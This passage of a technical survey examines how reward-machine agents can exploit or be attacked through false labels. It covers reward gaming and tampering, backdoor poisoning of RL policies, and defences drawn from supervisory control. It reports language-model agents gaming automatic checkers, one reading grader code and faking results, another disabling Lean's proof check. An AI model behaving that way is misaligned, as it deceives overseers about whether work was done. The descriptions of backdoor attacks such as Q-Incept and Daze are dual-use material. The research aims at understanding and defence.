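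Work on other kinds of agent has gone further in choosing what to alter. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) presents a method for calculating which of a robot's sensor readings to swap, within a limited budget, to make the robot as likely as possible to go to a decoy goal. In Symbol World, the obvious choice of decoy would be the wrong symbol. Nodari had ruled out searching for the best attack on a reward machine because it would need too much computation and too much knowledge of the agent. The sensor method can search for the best attack on the robot because it starts from a probabilistic model of how the robot interacts with its environment, which Nodari's attacker doesn't have.

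*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with attacks that change the states an agent observes. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the state and limits its size, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, so that it is hard to notice. Labels cannot change by a small amount in this way, because a proposition is either in the label or not. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can only alter fewer labels or choose changes that look like ordinary detector errors.

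## Can the labels be exploited during training?

During training, the agent learns from its rewards, so a false label can change the policy as well as the current episode. The agent may learn to trigger a faulty detector because this earns reward more easily than doing the task. An outsider may also corrupt the training data so that the agent learns behaviour the designer did not intend.

### A false detection that pays better than coffee

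Suppose a poster of a coffee cup hangs beside (4, 5), the square between the agent's starting square (4, 6) and the office at (4, 4). The detector uses camera images, so it reports coffee whenever the agent arrives at (4, 5). The real coffee machine is still at (3, 6), and γ is still 0.9.

| Route | Labels | Return recorded | Return with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, down, down | {coffee}, {}, {coffee}, {office} | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.729 |
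| Down, down | {coffee}, {office} | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the rewards the agent receives, the route without coffee is optimal. With enough training, the value of "down" at ⟨(4, 6), u₀⟩ converges to 0.9 and the value of "left" to 0.729, so Q-learning converges to a route the designer didn't intend. Reward shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so this route remains optimal. Counterfactual experience makes the agent learn it faster, because every visit to (4, 5) updates u₀ with the false detection, even if the agent already has coffee.

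The detector doesn't have to fail every time. Suppose it reports coffee at (4, 5) with probability p on each arrival, independently. If it reports nothing, the agent can be back at (4, 6) after two steps and fetch real coffee. Trying the poster first is worthwhile if

0.9p + (1 − p) × 0.9² × 0.729 > 0.729

which holds when p is above about 45%.

Much rarer errors can be worth waiting for if the task is long. Suppose the detector falsely reports coffee on 1% of all steps, wherever the agent is. An agent that stays one move from the office until this happens has an expected return W, where

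W = 0.9 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × W), so W ≈ 0.083

This is far less than 0.729, but more than the return from any real delivery that takes 25 steps or longer.

### Why a correct machine gives no protection

A proof that the coffee task's reward machine is correct covers only how the machine responds to labels, not whether the labels are accurate. The machine still works as intended when the agent triggers a false label by walking past the poster.

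A real delivery can also produce the labels {coffee} and then {office}, if the coffee machine is one step from the agent and the office is one step further. No simple reward machine, however large, can reward this delivery without also rewarding the false one.

Giving the reward machine more information would make false labels harder to exploit. The designer could add the proposition "the agent is in the kitchen" and require it together with coffee, so that the agent could exploit an error only where both detectors fail. A machine in the general form could also use the agent's coordinates to ignore coffee labels from squares without a coffee machine. But a designer who knows which squares those are could correct the labelling function instead.

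### Gaming and tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, for example by editing its code, from tampering with the information the function receives as input. In one example of input tampering, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving. In another, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped pictures to the camera lens.

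A reward machine fits this account well, with the machine as the reward function and the label stream as its input. The coffee label depends on the lighting, the camera and the classifier, so an agent that interferes with any of them can corrupt the input without altering the machine. The division between reward function and input is partly a choice. If the designer counts the classifier as part of the reward function, the camera image becomes the input. Everitt and colleagues accept that their definitions depend on which part of the environment one treats as the reward function.

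They also distinguish tampering from visiting states where the reward is already wrong. In the coffee task, the possibilities are:

| What the agent does | What it changes | Type of exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Walks past the poster | Nothing, since the detector was already wrong there | Gaming without tampering |
| Sticks the poster over the camera lens | How the label depends on the presence of coffee | Input tampering |
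| Edits the rules so that u₀ gives 1 at the office | The reward machine | Reward function tampering |

An agent in a gridworld usually has no action that could alter a detector, so gaming is the more immediate problem. A robot with an arm may be able to alter one.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to corrupt an observation it also needs for making decisions. Reward machines often lack this safeguard. The agent in the office navigates by its position and gets its labels separately, so it could still navigate after covering the coffee camera.

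### Do the proposed remedies carry over?

Everitt and colleagues propose several ways to design agents that gain nothing from tampering. They support these designs with arguments about incentives under stated assumptions, not with experiments.

In one proposal, current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates its plans with its present reward function, even if that function later changes. An agent that plans this way has no reason to rewrite its reward machine to make future rewards easier to get. The proposal applies to reward machines if "current reward function" means the whole machine. In the general form, an agent in u₀ that planned with only that state's reward function would have no reason to fetch coffee. Even when applied correctly, this remedy does not solve the poster problem, because the original machine already rewards the false detection.

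The first remedy Everitt and colleagues consider for input tampering is a reward that depends on the full history of observations and actions. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the reward function can give reward only when the agent follows that policy. A reward machine already uses history, but only the history of labels. To apply the remedy to the coffee task, the designer would have to add propositions for the agent's moves and reward only the sequence "left, right, down, down". Everitt and colleagues concede that such a reward is impractical, since anyone who could write it could usually program the policy directly.

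Their other proposal, which comes from earlier work by Bill Hibbard, bases the reward on the agent's belief about the world. The agent trains a model to predict its future observations, and the reward is computed from the model's internal summary of the current situation. An agent that has covered its camera may still believe that there are no diamonds in front of it. This works only if some observations reveal whether the task is done, and if the reward function translates the beliefs into reward correctly. In the office, the agent's only evidence of coffee is the coffee label. A model trained to predict that label would learn to predict {coffee} beside the poster, and its predictions would always be correct. The agent would need separate evidence, such as the weight of the cup.

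Parac and colleagues compute rewards from a belief that is based on the labels, so the agent can exploit that belief too. Suppose their coffee sensor again reports coffee each time the agent takes a reading at (3, 6). Suppose also that the office sensor leaves no uncertainty about whether the agent is at the office, so the reward there equals the agent's belief that it has coffee.

| Readings at (3, 6) | Belief in u₁ | Steps to the office | Return recorded | Expected true return if extra readings add no information |
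|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.651 | 4 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.878 | 5 | 0.576 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.957 | 6 | 0.565 | 0.385 |

The best policy for this reward is to take a second reading. If the sensor repeats its mistakes, that reading only delays the delivery, but the agent still earns more reward for taking it.

### Evidence from vision-model rewards

No published experiment on reward machines seems to have measured whether agents learn to seek out false detections. Parac and colleagues treat label errors as sensor noise, and Li and colleagues trained their agents on true rewards, so the agents gained no reward from false detections. In the GeoGrid tests of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the rewards that agents calculated for themselves closely matched the correct ones, which suggests that exploitation is not inevitable, at least with an accurate detector.

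The closest evidence comes from agents that use a vision-language model to detect success. Such a detector is like a labelling function with one proposition, "the task is complete". In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model's judgements as the only reward. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often signalled success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object.

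Gumbsch and colleagues then had a second model rewrite the instruction given to the detector and scored each version on a few expert demonstrations, with 100 times more weight on avoiding false detections than on catching real successes. On recordings of a robot placing a can, the rewritten instruction reduced the false detection rate from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of real successes detected also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Agents trained with the rewritten instructions did better in simulation. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they matched agents trained with true rewards.

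The 0% comes from clips of three expert demonstrations. Experts do not seek out scenes that confuse the detector, so the figure is weak evidence about the scenes an agent might find after thousands of attempts. To find errors of this kind before deployment, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses a more demanding test, generating imagined behaviour that the reward model scores highly. In a navigation task, this method kept false positives rare, whereas reward models trained by other methods wrongly favoured moving on past the goal. The same method could search for images that a coffee detector confidently mislabels.

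Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that their vision-language models gave false rewards over large areas of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, even for falling off cliffs. Across three environments, agents given these extra rewards scored 41% to 49% below agents that received a bonus for exploring. When the researchers simulated false and missing rewards separately, the false ones harmed learning more.

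Some of these errors would not affect a reward machine. The models compared whole recordings with written instructions and often ignored the order of events, so they might reward someone for servicing equipment before switching it off. A reward machine enforces the order itself. But the models also gave high scores to recordings that did the opposite of the instruction, and a detector with that fault would send false labels to any reward machine.

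In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), by contrast, agents trained only on a vision-language model's rewards also improved on the true reward. The two rewards differed by a consistent amount, but the true reward did not fall while the model's reward rose. The paper limits this finding to its training budget, and a longer run might have ended differently. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves the question of how such rewards hold up under optimisation to future work.

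In all these cases, the agent fooled or might fool a detector by what it did in front of it. Examples of agents altering their own observations are rarer. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from researchers, including one about an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. This resembles input tampering, but a single anecdote doesn't show how common it is.

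### Language-model agents and automatic checkers

Researchers have much more data on language-model agents that exploit automatic checks of their work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on computing tasks with shortcuts available. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but less reinforcement learning in its later training. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

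In one run, the checker tested only whether a report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up the numbers and submitted an empty file. Simple measures, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had people examine 456 agent runs and found exploits in 69% of them. The researchers selected these runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which exploits were deliberately elicited, so the 69% does not estimate how often agents cheat. One of their cases closely parallels a correct reward machine given a false label. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It submitted a file that switched off Lean's central check and then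 supplied an invalid proof. The scoring program ran as designed and gave full marks.

These checkers differ from a labelling function in several ways:

- They mostly examine files that the agent wrote, so the agent controls much of what they see. A labelling function examines the environment, where an agent has to find a misleading situation or create one.
- They usually run once, when the work is finished. A labelling function runs at every step, which gives the agent more opportunities to trigger a false detection.
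- The language models could sometimes read the checker's code and plan around it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent finds the poster by trial and error.

Thaman also tested models after training, so they did not learn the exploits from the benchmark. An agent training on the coffee task, however, would receive a reward each time it used the poster, and so would use it more often.

### Poisoned training data

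An outsider who can alter training data may try to plant a backdoor in the policy rather than just make it perform poorly. In a backdoor attack, the agent learns to take a particular action whenever it observes a trigger, such as a small pattern in the camera image, and behaves normally otherwise. The agent therefore does well in tests, and once the designer deploys it, the attacker can use the trigger to cause the action.

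Earlier attacks attached extreme rewards to the target action. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) show in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that these rewards are easy to detect. In an Atari game whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, two of the attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Flagging any reward outside the normal range catches both attacks with no false alarms, and clipping rewards to that range makes both fail.

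Their own attack, Q-Incept, keeps every reward within the range. Before the agent learns from its recorded episodes, the attacker picks steps where the agent's action led to a high return, inserts the trigger into the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns that the target action brought the good result, although it had taken a different action. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments and had little effect on normal performance.

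Q-Incept needs access to the training records. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze that needs only a malicious simulator and neither reads nor changes the rewards. If the agent sees the trigger and does not take the target action, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually lowers its return. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator carries out a normal action instead, so the agent loses nothing by complying. The backdoor carried over from simulation to a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at an intersection when the trigger appeared.

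In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari assumed that training systems are usually well protected. Daze gets around this protection if the designer installs a malicious simulator. The simulator often supplies the variables that the labelling function reads, as with the code generated by ARM-FM, so a malicious simulator could also falsify labels.

### Why a check on reward size would miss false labels

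Neither of these attacks targeted a reward machine. But an attacker who falsifies labels gets rewards within the normal range automatically. Let σ̃ₜ be the label after tampering and ũₜ the machine state that results:

ũₜ = δᵤ(ũₜ₋₁, σ̃ₜ) and r̃ₜ = δᵣ(ũₜ₋₁, σ̃ₜ)

The machine starts in u₀, and every transition leads to another of its own states, so ũₜ is always a state of the machine. While the task is running, every reward r̃ₜ therefore belongs to the set

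{δᵣ(u, σ) : u ∈ U, σ ∈ 2^P}

A reward machine can only output the rewards that the designer wrote on its edges, which for the coffee task are 0 and 1. No sequence of false labels can produce a reward of 6 or −5, so checking the range of the rewards won't detect false labels. Rerunning the machine on the stored labels won't detect them either, because it will produce exactly the same rewards.

The argument also applies to the general form, where a false label can select the wrong reward function, but the reward still lies within the range of the functions that the designer wrote. In the HalfCheetah task, for example, the agent earns the same 1,000 for a falsely reported lap as for a completed one.

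The one exception is a false label that triggers an edge with a reward the agent never receives in ordinary training, such as the −∞ in Alechina and Logan's coffee-and-mail machine. That label would stand out if the designer set the permitted range from past rewards instead of from the edges.

In the coffee task, false labels could be enough to create a backdoor. Suppose the agent is at (4, 6) with coffee, so its best move is down, with a return of 0.9. Whenever the trigger is visible and the agent moves up, the attacker reports {office}. The agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. No return from u₁ can be higher than 1, so the agent learns to go up when it sees the trigger. With counterfactual experience, the attacker doesn't have to wait until the agent has coffee, because the false label updates u₁ anyway.

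This relies on the coffee task giving only one reward per episode. Rathbun and colleagues prove that changing rewards within the normal range is not always enough. In their example, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9 if γ = 0.9. A single false reward of 1 for a different action is too small to outweigh that total.

Checking the return would catch some false labels that a check on individual rewards misses. A real delivery from (4, 6) takes at least four steps, so a return above 0.729 from that square is impossible with correct labels. The agent that exploits the poster gets a return of 0.9 and would fail this test. The designer has to know the shortest real route to apply the test, and an attacker can pass it by delaying the false office label until the fourth step.

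## Would methods made for random noise stop a deliberate attacker?

Methods made for random noise mostly would not stop a deliberate attacker. An agent that keeps a belief over machine states weighs each label by how often its detector is wrong, which works when errors are unrelated to their consequences. Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2016) point out in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* that attackers, unlike faults, choose their actions with intent to harm. An attacker can therefore alter only the one label in 500 that matters.

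### The same error rate, but a different error

Methods made for noise usually require the detector's error rates and treat its mistakes as independent. Parac and colleagues also keep their sensor model fixed, so if the coffee sensor started to miss every coffee machine, the agent would go on treating it as 99% accurate.

An attacker can violate both assumptions while barely changing the average error rate. In an episode of 500 steps, a sensor that is right 99% of the time makes about five mistakes without any attack. If an attacker also hides one coffee report, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, which is well within chance variation. But the probability of a miss on the coffee square rises from 1% to 100%.

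### Hiding one coffee report

Suppose the agent arrives at the coffee machine at (3, 6), the sensor reports coffee, and an attacker removes the report. The agent applies Bayes' rule to what it received, which is nothing. With coffee on two of the 108 squares, the probability that there was coffee is

(0.01 × 2/108) / (0.01 × 2/108 + 0.99 × 106/108) ≈ 0.02%

The agent now has the coffee but is almost certain that it doesn't. Its belief in u₁ is about 0.04%, including a similarly small amount left over from the starting square. An agent that trusted every label completely would have a belief of zero, so keeping a belief has barely helped.

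The belief gives more protection against a false report of coffee. If the attacker inserts "coffee" on a bare square, the agent's belief rises only to 65%. The difference arises because coffee is rare. "No coffee" is correct on 106 of the 108 squares, so the agent has little reason to doubt that label.

An agent that knew about the attacker would not do much better. Suppose it assumes that an attacker hides a share q of all coffee reports. The probability of a missing report on a coffee square is then 0.01 + 0.99q instead of 0.01. After a missing report, the agent's estimate of the probability of coffee rises to 0.95% with q = 0.5 and to 1.9% with q = 1, which is roughly the share of squares that have coffee. The attacker has removed the evidence of coffee from the label, so no formula can recover it from there.

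The agent needs evidence from another source, such as its own past visits. Verginis and colleagues' agent, which keeps a map of what is where, could use earlier readings of the same square. After three independent coffee reports at (3, 6), the odds that the square has coffee are 99³ × 2/106, or about 18,000 to 1. One hidden report divides these odds by 99, leaving 185 to 1, or a probability of 99.5%. The attacker would have to hide three reports to cancel three honest ones. Past readings help only if the coffee machines don't move.

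The predictor that Li and colleagues train on recorded episodes could also learn the pattern of an attack, but only if those episodes included an attack.

### Controllers that face inserted and deleted events

Control engineers have studied a very similar problem in discrete event systems. They model the system under control, called the plant, as a finite automaton that changes state as events occur. A controller, called the supervisor, observes some of these events and decides after each one which events to permit next, though there are some it cannot block. Events drive the supervisor much as labels drive a reward machine, so one false event can leave the supervisor in the wrong state.

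*Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) places the attacker between the sensors and the supervisor, where it can insert fake events or delete real ones. Deletion corresponds to a blinding attack, and combining deletion with insertion allows the replacements of a hallucination attack. Blinding is the more realistic threat when an attacker can intercept readings but cannot transmit false ones, as can happen in a wireless sensor network. A deleted event may leave no trace in a discrete event system, but it leaves an empty label in a reward machine's input because the machine receives a label at every step.

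In an example from Wakaiki and colleagues, a supervisor can do its job even when an attacker replaces every event it observes with an arbitrary one. A plant repeats the events a, b, c, d in that order, and the supervisor, which cannot observe c, must prevent a shortcut in which c follows directly after a. It only needs to count the events it observes, blocking c after the first in each round and permitting it after the second.

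Now suppose either of two attacks may be under way, and the supervisor isn't told which. The first may report a as b and d as a, and the second deletes every d. A supervisor could handle either attack alone. But if it receives a, b, a, b, the true sequence under the first attack may be a, b, d, a, after which the supervisor must block c. Under the second, it may be a, b, d, a, b, after which the supervisor must permit c. No supervisor can act correctly in both cases, because it receives the same sequence in each.

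### What a robust supervisor guarantees

Meira-Góes, Lafortune and Marchand (2020), in *Synthesis of Supervisors Robust Against Sensor Deception Attacks*, give a general method for finding a supervisor that an attacker cannot trick into causing damage. The designer supplies the plant's automaton, the events that the attacker can insert or delete, and a set of critical states in which damage would occur. The method then treats the problem as a game:

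1. The supervisor chooses which events to permit. The other side answers with a real event, an insertion or a deletion.
2. Each position in the game records every state the plant might be in, given what has happened so far.
3. The method removes all positions in which the plant might be in a critical state, along with those from which the supervisor could no longer be sure of avoiding one.
4. The remaining structure contains every robust supervisor. If nothing remains, no robust supervisor exists.

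The method guarantees that the plant never enters a critical state, whatever the attacker does with the compromised events. If the designer knows nothing about the attacker's strategy, the method assumes that the attacker may attack at every opportunity, which also covers all weaker strategies.

Meira-Góes and colleagues tested this on a robot moving around a small grid with obstacles, where an attacker could alter the movement readings from one area. The game had 18,649 positions. The supervisor they extracted kept the robot away from the obstacles and made sure it could always reach two chosen squares.

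### Why a learned agent cannot simply borrow the guarantee

The method needs a complete and correct model of the plant. A reinforcement learning agent starts without one, and if its input comes from a camera, there may be no manageable finite model. The designer also has to know which events an attacker can reach, because the supervisor treats the rest as reliable. Newer work keeps this requirement. *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Zheng, Shu and Lin, 2026) provides an algorithm that checks whether a supervisor can enforce a given specification under attack, but a person must first state which false sequences the attacker can substitute for each transition.

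The computation can also take extremely long. Its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of plant states, partly because the game tracks sets of possible states. The office map has 108 squares, which form 2¹⁰⁸ sets, or about 3 × 10³². An earlier method, from *Supervisor Synthesis to Thwart Cyber Attack with Bounded Sensor Reading Alterations* (Su, 2016), limits how long each altered sequence can be, but its worst-case running time is triply exponential.

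Even with a perfect model, a robust supervisor can prevent damage without letting the agent finish its task. Suppose that arriving at the office without coffee counts as critical, and that the coffee machine is sometimes empty, so the agent's position doesn't reveal whether it has coffee. If an attacker can insert coffee labels, and those labels are the only evidence that the agent has coffee, every robust supervisor must keep the agent out of the office. That would achieve the goal of the attacker in Nodari's thesis, who only wanted the agent to fail. In Meira-Góes and colleagues' running example, one of the two robust supervisors they extract can bring the system to a standstill.

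Wakaiki and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee, that the attacker can neither add to nor remove from the behaviour the specification allows. They prove that a supervisor can provide this guarantee exactly when two conditions hold. Events that the supervisor cannot block must never break the specification, and two histories that could produce the same readings after tampering must never require opposite decisions.

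A designer can use the second condition even without a model of the plant. If a coffee machine is sometimes empty, a successful pickup with a hidden report produces the same labels as a failed pickup. The agent should go to the office after a successful pickup and look for coffee elsewhere after a failed one. If it observes only the labels and its position, it can't learn to distinguish the two cases, however long it trains.

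### Which safeguards would help?

Most available safeguards address only part of the problem, and researchers have tested hardly any of them against an attacker who alters a reward machine's labels.

| Safeguard | Tests with random errors | Tests with a label attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant detectors | Only related propositions, such as colour and shape in RM-VLM | None found |
| Authenticated label channel | Not applicable | None found |
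| Checks for impossible sequences | Related methods: priors and preconditions in RM-VLM | None found |
| Independent completion signal | Assumed throughout Prob-IRM's experiments | None found |
| Recovery edges | Yes, in the cookie task | Yes, blinding in the cookie task |
| Training under altered labels | Yes, with imperfect detectors | None found |

**Redundant detectors.** A designer could add a scale that weighs the cup, so the agent doesn't rely on the camera alone. The table below assumes that each detector is 99% accurate, that their random errors are independent, and that an attacker hides one report.

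| Number of detectors | Belief in coffee if all report it | Belief if an attacker hides one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 65% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 99.5% |

A hidden report cancels one honest report, so the agent is left with as much evidence as if it had two fewer detectors. A theorem by Wakaiki and colleagues leads to a similar count without using probabilities. If an attacker controls one unknown group of sensors and can freely insert and delete their events, the supervisor must still work with any two of the groups removed. Suppose the agent has only a camera and a scale, and the camera reports an event but the scale doesn't. The attacker could have hidden the scale's report or forged the camera's. A third detector settles the disagreement by majority. By the same reasoning, the agent needs 2k + 1 detectors to withstand k compromised ones.

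Extra detectors also catch ordinary faults, provided they fail for different reasons. Three cameras looking at the same poster of a coffee cup would all wrongly report coffee. If all three reports travel over one connection, an attacker who controls it can alter all of them.

The labelling function can authenticate each label by attaching a cryptographic code, computed with a secret key that it shares with the agent. An attacker on the network cannot produce a valid code for a false label. The code should also cover the episode and step number, or the attacker could record a genuine coffee label and send it again later. It should cover the whole label, because if each proposition had its own code, the attacker could remove "cookie" from {2, cookie} and leave a valid {2}.

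Authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking a message. But a label is due at every step, even if it is empty, so the agent can notice when one is missing. This exposes a blinding attack that would otherwise be hidden, as long as the program does not treat a missing label as an empty one. Authentication also does nothing about errors that arise before the code is attached. A detector that mistakes a poster for coffee sends a false label with a valid code, and so does a labelling function that an attacker has taken over.

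A program could check for labels that should be impossible. In the gridworlds of Nodari's thesis, every correct label contains the number of the agent's room, so the program could detect an empty label immediately. This check would expose the attacks that replaced a complete label with an empty one, including those that made an agent fail in every episode. It would not expose an attacker who changes {2, cookie} to {2}, which is the normal label for room 2 when it has no cookie. In the office, an attacker who hides the coffee leaves an empty label, which also looks normal because most squares produce one.

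A careful attacker will make only changes that pass the checks. *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (Carvalho, Wu and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who inserts an event only when the supervisor would consider it possible. A statistical check could also flag sequences that are possible but unlikely. *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (2025) uses models that assign probabilities to events, which could support such a check. A single hidden report would still be hard to distinguish from an ordinary miss.

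The agent also needs a sensible response to an alarm. Meira-Góes and colleagues note that when earlier detection methods detect an attack, they make the supervisor disable every event it can. That may prevent damage, but an attacker who wants to stop the agent could trigger the alarm on purpose.

**An independent signal of task completion.** If a person confirms each delivery, falsely labelled deliveries earn nothing, and an agent in training has no reason to use the poster. The signal comes too late to help when a coffee report is hidden mid-episode, and it does not show which label was wrong. After training, it can raise an alarm but does not change what the agent does.

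Such an attack can also mislead a learner that has to work out the reward machine. Suppose an exploring agent in Prob-IRM delivers coffee after an attacker has hidden the report. The agent's belief that the task is complete is about 0.1%, so when the supervisor confirms success, the cross-entropy error is about 7. One such episode in every 11 keeps the average above the threshold of 0.6, even if the other ten have no error. The program would then search for a new machine although the old one was correct. It keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better, which gives some protection, but the attacked episodes also count towards that score.

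A **recovery edge**, a transition back to an earlier stage, can undo the effect of a single wrong label, but an attacker can disable it by hiding every label that triggers it, such as the button press in the cookie task. An attacker who can insert events may also trigger the edge just after the agent makes real progress, returning the machine to the earlier stage.

A designer can avoid this by using a clock that the label attacker cannot reach. For example, if the agent has looked for the cookie in one room for 50 steps without finding it, the machine could return to the state for "cookie in either room". This would help an agent that was searching the wrong room, if it had learned what to do after the reset. It would not help after a false coffee detection, because the agent reaches the office and ends the episode long before the time is up.

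**Training under altered labels.** An agent trained with missing and false labels can learn to allow for them, as the best of Li and colleagues' agents did in the mining task. Such training might also fix agents that react badly to an empty label only because they have never seen one. The rewards must not come from the altered labels, or the agent will learn to value whatever the attacker reports.

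Training with randomly altered labels is poor preparation for an attacker who chooses the alterations. If training in Symbol World randomly alters 1% of labels, roughly one episode in 1,000 begins with a false instruction, whereas an attacker could make every episode begin with one.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a more capable opponent, which falsifies rewards instead of labels. It sees the state, the action and the true reward before it picks a false one, and an adaptive version also uses the agent's past behaviour. But it can act only with probability ε at each step, so the timing of its attacks is random. To prepare an agent for the attacker who hides one coffee report, the training opponent would need to be limited to a certain number of changes but free to choose when to make them.
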